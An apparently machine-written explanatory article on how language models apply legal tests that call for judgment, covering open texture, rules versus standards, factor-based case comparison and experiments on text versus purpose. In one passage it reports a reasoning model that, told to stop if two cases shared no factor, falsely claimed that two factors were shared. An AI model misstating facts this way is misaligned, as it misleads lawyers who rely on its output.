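# How language models apply legal tests that call for judgment

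## Legal tests that leave room for judgment

A legal test sets the conditions under which, for example, a contract is binding, a driver is negligent, or a person who fears persecution counts as a refugee. Some tests depend on a number or a date, but many depend on a word such as "reasonable" or require weighing several considerations. Competent lawyers can disagree when they apply such a test to the same facts. People now put these questions to large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text they receive. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) cite judges who do this and an Iowa school district that in 2023 used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts".

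*James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Judge Branch, 2024), an insurance dispute from Alabama, is a small example of the task. Snell, a landscaper, sank a trampoline into a client's back yard. He dug the pit, put in a drain, and built concrete-block retaining walls with a wooden cap. A girl's father later sued, alleging that she had fallen off the trampoline and hit her face on the wooden cap. Snell asked his insurer to defend him under a policy that covered injuries arising from "landscaping" but did not define the word. The district court held that the everyday meaning of "landscaping" did not include installing a trampoline.

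On appeal, Judge Kevin Newsom spent hours on the same question. Dictionaries gave him no single criterion. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and requiring it to improve appearance would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. Half as a joke, he had a clerk put the question to ChatGPT. Its reply was yes, on the grounds that landscaping means altering the visible features of an outdoor area for aesthetic or practical purposes, and an in-ground trampoline does that. A new garage would also fit this definition, which suggests that it is too broad to settle much. Google's Bard gave a more equivocal reply. The appeals court did not have to decide what the word means, because Snell lost on another ground. He had ticked "No" to a question on his application about building recreational or playground equipment, and under Alabama law the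 application is part of the policy.

### Open texture

The difficulty with "landscaping" is called open texture, a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain his idea this way: a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether the predicate applies. One of Waismann's examples is a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new sort of radiation. Nobody has ever had to decide whether to call such a substance gold, so past usage doesn't determine whether the word applies.

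Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People use "heap" or "tall" loosely, and a sharper definition can fix that. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, suggest calling a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 meters. No definition can eliminate open texture, because nobody knows beforehand where the doubt will come from. "Mother" seemed precise enough until medicine allowed one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. Waismann's distinction is still disputed. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that he was wrong to treat open texture as the mere possibility of vagueness.

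H.L.A. Hart carried the term into legal theory in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that no vehicle may enter the park. A motor-car is a vehicle if anything is. Bicycles, airplanes and roller skates have some features of the plain case and lack others, and no general agreement dictates what to call them. Deciding about one of these, Hart argued, is no longer a matter of recognizing an instance. Someone has to ask whether the new case resembles the plain one closely enough, in the respects that matter, and the conclusion is "in effect a choice", even if a perfectly reasonable one. (Lon Fuller had objected in 1958 that even the plain cases depend on a rule's purpose, a dispute that Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, took into the laboratory.)

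Waismann used "open texture" for unforeseen cases. Hart uses it more loosely, since his example of a bicycle is a foreseeable case. Hart's sense is the useful one for law. In this sense, a legal term has open texture when its clear cases are settled but its application to some new cases is not.

Hart gave two reasons why more careful drafting cannot remove the uncertainty. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and as a result their aims are incomplete. Whoever banned vehicles from the park decided that quiet there matters more than driving a car through it, but not whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because that case had not occurred to them. A longer definition does not supply the missing decision. If the drafter makes a few features of the plain case decisive, such as wheels and a motor, the ban will also cover motorized wheelchairs,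 regardless of what anyone would have wanted on seeing one. Definitions and canons of interpretation also consist of general words, whose margins are uncertain too. Hart granted that canons reduce doubt, but they do not eliminate it.

Lawmakers do not always want the margin gone, either. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, point out that loose wording lets a law adapt to new technology and leaves discretion to the officials who apply it. They also propose a way to measure how wide the margin is. Several raters judge whether a policy permits each of a set of cases. If x̄ is the average judgment on one case, from 0 for "prohibited" to 1 for "permitted", the disagreement on that case is

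4x̄(1 − x̄),

and the ambiguity of the policy is the mean of these scores. Full agreement gives 0, an even split gives 1, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.36. A case also scores 1 if every rater is individually unable to say whether the policy covers it, so the measure picks up private doubt as well as open dispute. The score depends on which cases and which raters go in, and it can only compare texts within one set-up.

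That dependence fits the subject, because a reader cannot see open texture from the words alone. Dong and colleagues built a set of policies whose tone was misleading, including some that sounded decisive but were disputed in application. A language model that rated the texts directly failed to distinguish the clear policies from the contested ones, but the case-by-case score did distinguish them, even when a model simulated the raters. People also have trouble identifying open texture. In *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, Guitton and colleagues (2025) had twelve annotators assess which terms in the European Union's data protection regulation are open-textured and found, as earlier work had, that annotators agree little.

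### Rules and standards

Legislators can choose how much to settle in advance by writing a rule, which fixes its conditions beforehand, or a standard, such as "reasonable care", which leaves its application to judgment in the particular case. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the stock example of a rule, a speed limit under which a driver doing more than 65 miles per hour has broken the law regardless of any other circumstance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) locates the difference in timing, with a standard getting its content after people act rather than before. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), an encyclopedia entry, illustrates this with water pollution. A rule would list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would ban releases of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after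 a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

The difference between rules and standards is one of degree. Kaplow imagines that everyone knows courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. A law worded as a standard would then work almost like a rule, because people could look up the answer before they act. Likewise, if everyone knew that an agency followed a particular language model's answers, people could query the model first, and the standard would become more like a rule, provided the answers stayed consistent.

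It would be a mistake to think that only standards need judgment. "No vehicles in the park" is a rule, and it has an open-textured word in the middle of it. What sets standards apart is that judgment is needed in nearly every case, with only the extremes settled. Hart's account of reasonable care shows why lawmakers accept this. The aim is to avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much else, and the sacrifice varies with the facts. Stopping, looking and listening at a crossing costs a driver almost nothing, unless he has a man bleeding to death in the car. (What "reasonable" means in the first place, what people usually do or what they ought to do, is a question with its own theories.)

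The distinction also limits what software can check. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal for legal AI whose output a program can formally verify, gives deadline calculations, tax computations and eligibility rules as examples of suitable material. For open-textured analysis, it proposes a narrower check. A program could confirm that an argument addresses every required factor, in the correct order, with valid links between the steps, but it could not prove whether the driver took reasonable care.

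### How the parts of a test combine

Legal tests differ in structure as well as wording. *Rule Synthesis*, a chapter for law students in the Legal Writing Manual, gives examples of the main kinds.

Some legal tests require every condition, or element, to hold. To establish burglary, the state must show a breaking, an entering, a dwelling house, that the house is another's, and an intent to commit a theft or felony inside. Someone who judges each of these five elements correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The final answer can still be right despite errors, because one element that truly fails is enough to defeat the charge. This is a reason to check each element as well as the outcome.

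In other tests, any one condition on a list is enough. A student breaches an honor code by knowingly deceiving someone in authority about an academic matter, or by acting to gain an unfair advantage over another student. A test can also combine the two structures. Burglary requires all of its elements, but either of two intentions satisfies the last one.

A third group of tests uses factors, which are kinds of fact that count for or against a conclusion but do not decide it alone. To determine whether the police have seized a person, a court considers the time and place of the encounter, the officer's words and tone of voice, the presence of several officers, any display of a weapon and any physical touching. No factor is required, and the court cannot decide by counting factors, because one strong factor can outweigh two weak ones.

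Finally, a court may have to weigh one interest against another. American courts judge a law enforcement practice by weighing the legitimate government interests it promotes against its intrusion on the individual's constitutional protection from unreasonable searches and seizures.

Sources define "balancing test" differently. *Creating Effective Rule Statements* (Smith and Gayden, 2025) uses the term only for weighing opposed considerations, and uses "totality test" when a court adds up many factors. The Legal Writing Manual puts some factor lists under balancing. In the broad sense, a balancing test is any test that a court decides by weighing factors or interests against each other. Some tests fall between the categories. For example, a court may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract only if both the bargaining and the terms were unfair. This sounds like two elements, but the worse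 the terms are, the less unfairness in the bargaining the court requires.

For a language model, the important distinction is between tests that list elements and tests that weigh factors. If a test requires "all of these" or "any of these", the result follows logically once each element is decided. Weighing has no comparable formula, so a court or a model has to judge how much a raised voice counts against an open door.

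### What a model receives and what it returns

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a model to get a response. For a legal test, it usually contains instructions, the legal text and the facts. Posner and Saran (2026) describe theirs in unusual detail in *Judge AI*. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The defendant was a general who had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. In the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the rest of the input, they told the model that it was an appeals judge and had to affirm or reverse. The rest of the input was the material a judge would have: agreed facts, briefs from both sides, the statute, a precedent and the trial judgment.

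The model gave a decision and a short paragraph of reasons, but that paragraph may not describe how the model reached the decision. Posner and Saran took their materials from an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which 31 US federal judges were harder on an unsympathetic defendant than on a sympathetic one, although sympathy had no legal bearing on the case. None of the judges' written reasons mentioned sympathy, and a model's written reasons are not obviously more trustworthy.

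Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each next word. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, documentation for a web programming framework, explains that the model has a list of possible next words, each with a probability, and draws one. Near zero, it almost always draws the most likely one. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. With these models, users typically set a level of "reasoning effort" instead of a temperature, and OpenAI's developer reference offers levels from "none" upward. According to Nette, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI return an error if a user sends a temperature, while Google's Gemini ignores it without warning. This matters for legal experiments because researchers have often set temperature to zero to get repeatable answers. Anyone who tries this on a model that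 ignores the setting will wrongly believe they have removed the element of chance.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with reference answers against which researchers score a model. LegalBench, which Posner and Saran cite, has 162 tasks in six categories of legal reasoning.

Most such tasks require one answer, and most users want one. A model may then give one reading of a term as though it were the only one, even when the term allows several legitimate readings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "ambiguity collapse". They accept that a model often has to pick a reading to be useful, but they worry about cases where its choice replaces deliberation that people ought to have had. That worry applies with some force to law, where a judge who picks a reading must justify it and a higher court can reverse it. The form of the question also matters. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes experiments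 that turn legal interpretation into yes-or-no questions. Leading models were less sensitive to prompt framing than smaller ones, and their answers correlated to some degree with human judgments, but a forced yes or no could still be implausible.

### Where an answer can go wrong

A model may get the facts wrong before it starts any legal reasoning. GPT-4o could take in about 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, but the trial judgments ran to roughly 229,000. Posner and Saran therefore had the model summarize the judgment and the precedent first, and they acknowledge that a summary can omit an important nuance. In a real trial, the facts are also in dispute. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, observe that training on legal texts does not help a model tell whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time. When the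 evidence doesn't settle a fact, the court has to apply the burden of proof, the rules that determine which side loses, and a model that simply picks the more likely story fails to apply those rules.

A model can also apply the wrong law. Linna and Linna's examples include the law of the wrong country, a version of a statute that was not in force when the events happened, and a general act where a special consumer act takes priority. Another example is Snell's case, where ChatGPT was asked whether "landscaping" covered a trampoline. The court decided the appeal on a ticked box on a form and an Alabama statute that made the form part of the contract, so even a good answer about the meaning of "landscaping" could not have addressed the deciding point.

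Even when a model has the facts and the law right, it may read a term too broadly or too narrowly. Defining "landscaping" as any visible change to a yard would include most outdoor building work, while limiting it to plants would exclude a garden path.

In a balancing test, a model may identify every factor but give one of them the wrong weight. People do this too, and GPT-4o did it less than federal judges on the measure Posner and Saran used. Its decisions followed precedent and did not shift significantly with sympathy, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran also saw a possible bias toward affirming, because the model upheld convictions more often than law students did even when precedent pointed to reversal, though that difference was not statistically significant. They concede that sympathy might have some relevance, since remorse could bear on what the defendant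 intended. Judging a weight wrong requires a view of the right weight, and lawyers may disagree about what that is.

Lastly, a model may give different answers to the same question. Posner and Saran ran each version of their case 25 times, changing only the number that seeds the model's random choices. The model affirmed in all 25 runs when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction. It affirmed in 24 of 25 when the defendant was unsympathetic and the precedent was the same, although that version should have been the easiest to affirm.

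## Finding the relevant factors and comparing decided cases

A court can only weigh factors that someone has noticed. Most facts in a case file count for neither side, and lawyers learn which ones matter largely from decided cases. They argue about a new case by pointing out how it resembles or differs from a decided one. Researchers in AI and law formalized this practice long before language models existed, mainly for American trade secret law. Using their scheme, an experimenter can compute how two cases compare and check a model's answer against the result.

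### Trade secret disputes as sets of factors

A business can sue over a trade secret, such as a formula that its competitors do not know, if someone obtains it by improper means or breaks a confidence. Two early programs represented such disputes as data. Kevin Ashley's HYPO described a case by its "dimensions", factual differences that favor one party or the other. Vincent Aleven's CATO, a program for teaching argument from cases, organized these dimensions into factors. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26 factors, 13 for each side. Those that help the plaintiff include that the plaintiff adopted security measures (F6) and that the defendant knew the information was confidential (F21). Those that help the defendant include that the plaintiff took no security measures (F19) and that the plaintiff waived confidentiality by agreement (F23).

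CATO also arranges the factors in a hierarchy, with legal concerns above the factors and the issues on which the claim depends above the concerns. For example, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential supports the concern that he had notice of confidentiality. That concern in turn supports the conclusion, at the issue level, that the parties had a confidential relationship. A lawyer can use the upper levels to argue that two cases with different facts are alike at a more general level, for instance because a signed agreement and a stern warning may both give notice.

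The scheme simplifies the law by treating each factor as either present or absent, so a locked drawer and a guarded vault count equally as security measures. In *Lessons From Implementing Factors with Magnitude*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson built a CATO-style system whose factors vary in strength, and found that it needed thresholds and weights as well as an order of preference among values.

### Recognizing a factor in a text

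Comparing cases this way first requires reading a narrative and deciding which factors it contains. Zhang and Ashley looked for signs of this step inside three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. For every token, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers left the models unchanged and trained a linear classifier, or probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activations to score whether a given factor is present. They measured the probe's success by AUC, the chance that it scores a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 means perfect separation. On passages that the probe had not seen in training, the AUC at the best layer was between 0.998 and 1.000 for all 26 factors in all three models.

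Zhang and Ashley also trained a much simpler classifier without a language model, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It did nearly as well, with a near-perfect AUC. The passages make the task easy for such a classifier. Another language model wrote them, two to four sentences each, and the researchers kept only those that express one target factor plus whatever follows from it. Three of their four sample passages for "no security measures" mention a shared drive "with no access controls", though the industry and the type of information vary. A classifier can recognize the factor in those three from the words in that phrase, without any concept of a security measure.

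The probes therefore show that the activations contain information about the factors, but not whether that information goes beyond the wording. Zhang and Ashley propose testing this with passages that keep the words but change the legal facts, such as one where somebody other than the plaintiff took the security measures. They also broke the activations down into thousands of candidate features and looked for the single feature that best predicts each factor. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature best predicted both "the information could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant actually reverse-engineered it", although the first is a fact about the product and the second is about the defendant's conduct. A feature that responds only to the topic of reverse engineering could produce this result. The study also did not alter any feature to see whether the model's answers change, so we don't know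 whether the models use this information.

Relevant factors are harder to identify in real opinions than in passages written to order. One research group has long studied police stops in the United States, where an officer needs reasonable suspicion to detain a motorist. Opinions on these stops recite facts like nervousness or an implausible travel story. In *Toward Automatically Identifying Legally Relevant Factors*, Gray et al. expected the factors of suspicion to be harder to identify than those in disputes over internet domain names, partly because the facts of the stops are more diverse. In 2024, Gray, Savelka and colleagues reported in *Empirical legal analysis simplified* that automatic labeling reduces the work of finding these factors in large numbers of cases and improves machine predictions of the outcome.

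In that work, people had supplied the list of factors. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024), Gray, Savelka and colleagues had models draft the list. They picked 50 stop cases at random, had GPT-4 Turbo extract each court's analysis and conclusion, and asked for the factors that directly support a conclusion about reasonable suspicion. One entry in the rough list, "Driver's Behavior and Statements", combines unusual nervousness, implausible explanations and changes in the driver's story, which a court might well weigh separately. With a little human editing, the lists predicted outcomes moderately well, but less well than factors defined by experts. The task was also easier than a lawyer's, because a judge writing the analysis section has already picked out the facts that matter, while a lawyer with a new client has to find them among many more.

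Ali, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentation and Judgement Factors*, generated factors for Indian insurance disputes that, like CATO's, each favor one side. For example, the insurer is favored if the owner of a stolen car did not hand in the original ignition key. They then tested whether such factors help GPT-4o mini identify the winning party. Accuracy rose from 71% to 72% on 104 vehicle disputes, a gain of about one case, and from 60% to 65% on 72 life insurance disputes, a gain of about four. On the vehicle disputes, the model's accuracy without the factors was not far above the 66% it would have scored by always choosing the insured party.

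Models do better when they only have to copy out what a court decided. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), a study of custody rulings, four runs of a model agreed with the reference labels on appeal outcomes about as well as human annotators did (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.85 to 0.89 for the model and 0.89 for the humans). Facts that seem plain are harder to extract than outcomes. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) extracted details such as the reason for a police check from 200 Slovak drunk-driving verdicts. After they rewrote vague instructions, the share of correct values rose from 52% to 70%, and law students doing the same work also agreed with each other more. On the reason for the check, two runs of the same model had a kappa of 0.67 with each other but only 0.12 with the reference answers, so the model was fairly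 consistent but mostly wrong by the students' reading. None of the extracted details favors a side by itself, so a lawyer would still have to turn them into factors.

### Following and distinguishing a precedent

Under the doctrine of stare decisis, an American court is supposed to follow earlier rulings on similar facts. A lawyer with a helpful precedent therefore stresses the factors it shares with the present case, and the opponent distinguishes it by stressing the differences. HYPO modeled this as a three-step argument. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In the current case, the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement that did not specify what was confidential, and the plaintiff waived confidentiality.

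The plaintiff first cites a precedent that a plaintiff won and in which the defendant had also signed a nondisclosure agreement. The defendant replies that in that precedent the defendant had bribed an employee, and nobody did so here. He then cites a second precedent, which a defendant won and which also involved an unspecific agreement. In rebuttal, the plaintiff distinguishes the second precedent, because its list of factors doesn't include a signed agreement. (An unspecific agreement without any agreement is an odd case, and a sign that a program put the facts together.)

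Zhang and colleagues had eight models write such arguments from lists of factors, with 30 sets of three cases for each test. The models seldom invented a factor, and their error rate, relative to the number of factors supplied, stayed below 10% whenever an argument was possible. They mentioned only 42% to 85% of the factors in the cases, but a good advocate doesn't recite every fact, and most of the models had to fit the whole argument into 500 tokens even though each case had about a dozen factors.

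Failures on the last test are harder to excuse, because the current case shared no factor with either precedent and the instructions told the models to say so and stop. GPT-4o did this 87% of the time, while three of the eight models never did. In one instance, DeepSeek's reasoning model noted that it should stop if it found no common factors, then claimed that two factors were common to both cases. A lawyer who relied on such an answer would be citing a case that shares no factor with hers. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

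### Which differences matter

Any two cases differ somewhere, so the skill in distinguishing lies in picking a difference that matters. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned CATO's account of this into formal rules. Let the current case have the set of factors F₁, and let the precedent have the set F₂ and the winner o₂. Write s(f) for the side that a factor f favors. Then f is a distinction if

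f ∈ F₂, f ∉ F₁ and s(f) = o₂, or

f ∈ F₁, f ∉ F₂ and s(f) ≠ o₂.

Either the winner of the precedent had a point in his favor that is missing from the current case, or the current case has a point favoring the side that lost the precedent, which was missing there. Each difference is a reason to think the current case might come out differently.

The remaining definitions use the hierarchy, in which each link is either strong or weak. A path from a factor up to a concern is strong only if every link in it is strong. An opposing factor with a strong path to a concern blocks the support of any factor in the same case whose path to that concern is weak. For example, if a locked laboratory were only weak evidence that a firm guarded its secret, and publishing the formula were strong evidence that it did not, publication would block the locked laboratory's support. A factor gives effective support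 to a concern if its path is strong or if nothing blocks its support.

A distinction is a factor that one case has and the other lacks. A lawyer can emphasize it if it effectively supports a concern or issue for which the other case has no effective support on the same side. The opponent can downplay it if it effectively supports a concern or issue for which a different factor gives the other case such support. Both can be true of one distinction, because a factor may support several concerns and issues. A distinction is significant if one lawyer can emphasize it and the other cannot downplay it. This means that the other case has no effective support on the same side for any concern or issue in the hierarchy that the factor effectively supports.

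In the paper's example, a company sues a former employee who knew the information was confidential (F21, for the plaintiff). The company had no security measures (F19) and had waived confidentiality (F23), and both factors favor the defendant. In the precedent, the only factor was the lack of security measures, and the defendant won.

Both cases have F19, so it does not distinguish them. F23 appears only in the current case, but it favors the defendant, the side that won the precedent. It makes the defendant's position stronger than in the precedent, so it gives no reason to depart from that result. F21 also appears only in the current case, but it favors the plaintiff, the side that lost the precedent, so it is the only distinction.

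F21 supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which in turn supports the issue of a confidential relationship. In the example's hierarchy, F19 and F23 cannot block F21 because they bear on a different concern, the plaintiff's efforts to keep the information secret. The precedent contains no factors for the plaintiff. The plaintiff's lawyer can therefore emphasize F21 and the defendant's lawyer cannot downplay it. This makes the distinction significant and gives the company a good argument that the precedent should not decide its case.

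In a second example from Zhang and colleagues' error analysis, a distinction is not significant because the opponent can downplay it. The parties' products are identical in the current case (F18, which favors the plaintiff) but not in the precedent. F18 supports a finding that the defendant used the information, and the precedent has no factor for the plaintiff on that issue, so the distinction would be significant if F18 supported nothing else. But F18 also supports a finding of improper means. The defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques (F22), which strongly supports the same finding by another route, so the opponent can downplay F18. The open model gpt-oss-120b missed the route from F22 and gave the wrong answer.

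### How models did on the full comparison

Zhang and colleagues gave models three tasks, each with 253 instances. The models had to identify all distinctions between two cases in the first task, the role of one given distinction in the second, and all significant distinctions in the third. Every case had four factors. A program generated the pairs of cases, and a solver applied the formal rules to compute the correct answers. For the second and third tasks, the models also received the hierarchy as text.

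| Model | All distinctions | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100% | 30.04% | 0.00% |

Every model completely solved the first task, which only requires comparing two short lists. Reasoning helped a great deal on the other two tasks, as the two versions of Qwen3 show. But even the best model got the full task wrong about two-thirds of the time.

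Part of that fall comes from the scoring. An answer to the third task counts as correct only if the whole set matches the solver's, so a model that finds three of four significant distinctions scores zero, the same as one that finds none. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose a pair of cases has four distinctions, as in the instance with the identical products, and a model judges each one independently, with the same accuracy as in the second task. Qwen3 with reasoning would then get all four right about 38% of the time (0.7866⁴), which is close to its actual 34%. GPT-5 would get all four right about 72% of the time. Even with eight distinctions, the most that two four-factor cases can produce, it would score about 52%, more than twice its actual score. Strict scoring therefore doesn't fully explain GPT-5's fall, unless the distinctions in the third task were much harder than those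 in the second.

GPT-5 may lose track when it has to examine many paths in one answer, or the test may be flawed. The paper's statements of its rules differ slightly. For example, the appendix places the downplaying factor in the current case, while the prompts place it in the other case, as in the account above. The text describes the second task as a pair of yes-or-no answers, but the prompt calls for only one. If the solver used one wording and the prompt another, a model would lose points for following the prompt. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b differed widely on the second task but solved 59, 55 and 57 of the 253 instances in the third, which is at least compatible with a shared obstacle such as a mismatch of this kind. Scoring each distinction, in addition to the exact match, would help to tell the explanations apart.

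Other researchers score more leniently where the law allows more than one answer. *Validate Your Authority* (2026), a benchmark on how later decisions treat a precedent, counts a model's label as correct if it matches any label that experts found acceptable. Zhang and colleagues didn't need to do this because their rules always produce one answer. But this also limits how well their scores measure judgment. The blocking rule settles every conflict between a strong and a weak factor mechanically, whereas a court would have to weigh them. The test therefore measures whether a model can trace paths through a diagram without mistakes, not whether it knows how much a waiver should count against a defendant's guilty knowledge.

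The cases are also artificial in form. The models saw codes such as "F6(p)" instead of a story, so they did not have to decide whether a shared password amounts to a security measure. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a model given a familiar story might retrieve an existing analysis and appear to reason when it does not. That is a fair point, but removing the story also removes meaning that a lawyer would use to see which differences matter.

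The title's claim about thinking longer needs qualifying too. On the second task, GPT-5 used about 4,456 reasoning tokens when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right, and most of the other models also used more when they were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the opposite on both harder tasks. Difficult instances probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the figures don't show that a model would do better by stopping sooner. All of the models date from 2025 and have since been superseded, so their scores are poor evidence of what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

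### How current models use decided cases

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question, how past decisions sway current models when a request is a close call. The experiment used 65 requests under nine consumer policies, such as refund and warranty terms. In one request, an Airbnb guest wants money back because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences. With each request, the model saw three past cases that were near-copies of it, with a few facts changed so that the policy clearly called for approval or denial. The researchers varied the facts and recorded decisions of these past cases independently.

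Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in the largest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. With one set of cases, Sol's decisions moved slightly away from the recorded ones.

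The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases came without decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing strong claims than after seeing weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. Ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to having no water. This contrast effect has little to do with precedent, because a strong claim with no recorded decision doesn't show how strong a claim must be to be approved.

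In formal theories of precedent, a past decision binds a later case that is at least as strong for the side that won. So if the company denied a stronger claim than the present one, it should deny this one too, and if it approved a weaker claim, it should approve this one. DeepSeek approved 52% of requests when it saw no past cases, 6% after denials of stronger claims and 77% after approvals of weaker ones. In the two combinations where past decisions don't bind, the rates were 40% after approvals of stronger claims and 32% after denials of weaker ones. The largest shifts thus came where past decisions bind, as a good lawyer would expect. But a simpler explanation also fits. If a model copies recorded decisions and is also subject to the contrast effect, both influences push the same way where past decisions bind, which would produce the largest shifts there without any reasoning from precedent.

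We can't yet conclude that the largest models neglect precedent, because Yao and colleagues instructed every model to decide by applying the written criteria. Under such a policy, a mistaken past decision has no authority. In a common-law court, however, the past decision is itself a source of law, and a model that gave it no weight would make a legal error.

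## Cases that fit the words of a test but not its purpose

Comparing cases only helps when there are decided cases to compare. Without them, a person applying a test has its words and its purpose, which can lead to different answers. Suppose a restaurant owner bans dogs after one ran around barking and annoyed the diners. Later a blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog. The case is a literal fit, meaning that its facts match the words of the rule, regardless of the rule's purpose. But the owner made the rule to keep dogs from bothering the diners, and the guide dog doesn't bother them.

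If the accepted interpretation of the ban exempts guide dogs, anyone who finds the blind man in breach commits over-inclusion: they find a test satisfied by a case that it does not cover. If the accepted interpretation follows the words, the same finding is correct. (Frederick Schauer, the legal philosopher from whom the example comes, uses "overinclusion" for a property of the rule itself, whose text covers harmless conduct. His "underinclusion" is the reverse, as when a ban on dogs does not cover a noisy monkey.)

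### Hart, Fuller and the memorial truck

Fuller used a case of this kind to argue, against Hart, that even plain cases depend on a rule's purpose. Some citizens want to mount a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park, and others, who think it an eyesore, appeal to the ban on vehicles. The truck still runs, so it is clearly a vehicle, but Fuller thought the ban obviously did not apply, since a truck on a pedestal endangers nobody. In his view, we don't notice the rule's purpose when we apply it to an ordinary car because the purpose and the wording lead to the same result.

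There are good reasons to follow a rule's words even when the result is awkward, and Struchiner and colleagues summarize those that Schauer and others give. Reading a text is quicker and takes less effort than working out the best outcome each time, and judges who try to work it out may make more mistakes overall than judges who follow the text. People who disagree about values can also agree on a text, so they know what to expect of each other. Finding that someone broke a rule also doesn't require punishing them, so a follower of Hart could say that the memorial breaks the ban but that the town should keep it.

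### How people judge such cases

Struchiner and colleagues treated the dispute as a question about how people use rules, and asked 272 volunteers whether various visitors had broken the restaurant's ban. Each volunteer judged four of eight cases. Nearly everyone (96%) found a violation when the dog misbehaved, and almost nobody (7%) did when the animal was a goldfish. They split almost evenly on the guide dog, with 48% finding a violation.

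Another quiet dog, which sat in a purse and looked like a toy, fared much worse, at 90%. The volunteers rated the two animals about equally on whether they were dogs and on whether they bothered other customers, so the rule's text and purpose can't explain the 42-point gap. Most likely, people know from outside the rule that guide dogs are an established exception to bans on dogs.

A second experiment tested 200 volunteers on four rules, including a ban on shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. For each rule, the researchers varied separately whether someone broke the text and whether he defeated the purpose. For example, a guest who tries on brand-new shoes breaks only the text, while one who walks in barefoot after crossing mud defeats only the purpose. Both text and purpose affected the volunteers' judgments, but the text had more weight. The estimated chance that a volunteer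 found a violation was 93% when the conduct went against both, 62% when it went against the text only, 22% when it went against the purpose only, and 4% when it went against neither. Among volunteers with legal training, the chance was 58% for text only and 25% for purpose only.

How the question is asked may affect the balance between text and purpose. In both experiments, the volunteers also rated separately how far the conduct went against each. In a third experiment, each person answered only one question, and moral blame predicted findings of violation about as well as the text did. The cases in that experiment were also less clear, which alone could explain the change. The researchers concluded that people rely more on moral purpose when they judge spontaneously and more on text when they analyze.

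### The same cases put to language models

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports five experiments that tested 13 models on cases of this kind. In the first, 115 people and four models rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule. The vignettes covered four rules, each with the same four combinations of text and purpose. Half of the vignettes were already published, so they may have been in the models' training data. The researchers wrote the other half after the models' training cutoffs. For example, a blind man with a guide dog in the published set became a disabled man with a service dog in the new set, and a man with a naughty monkey became a woman with a squawking parrot.

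The effects below are the number of points by which a violation of the text, or of the purpose, raised the ratings.

| | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of text, people | 3.08 | 2.78 |
| Effect of text, four models | 3.08 to 4.2 | 2.62 to 3.54 |
| Effect of purpose, four models | 1.7 to 2.56 | 2.43 to 3.19 |

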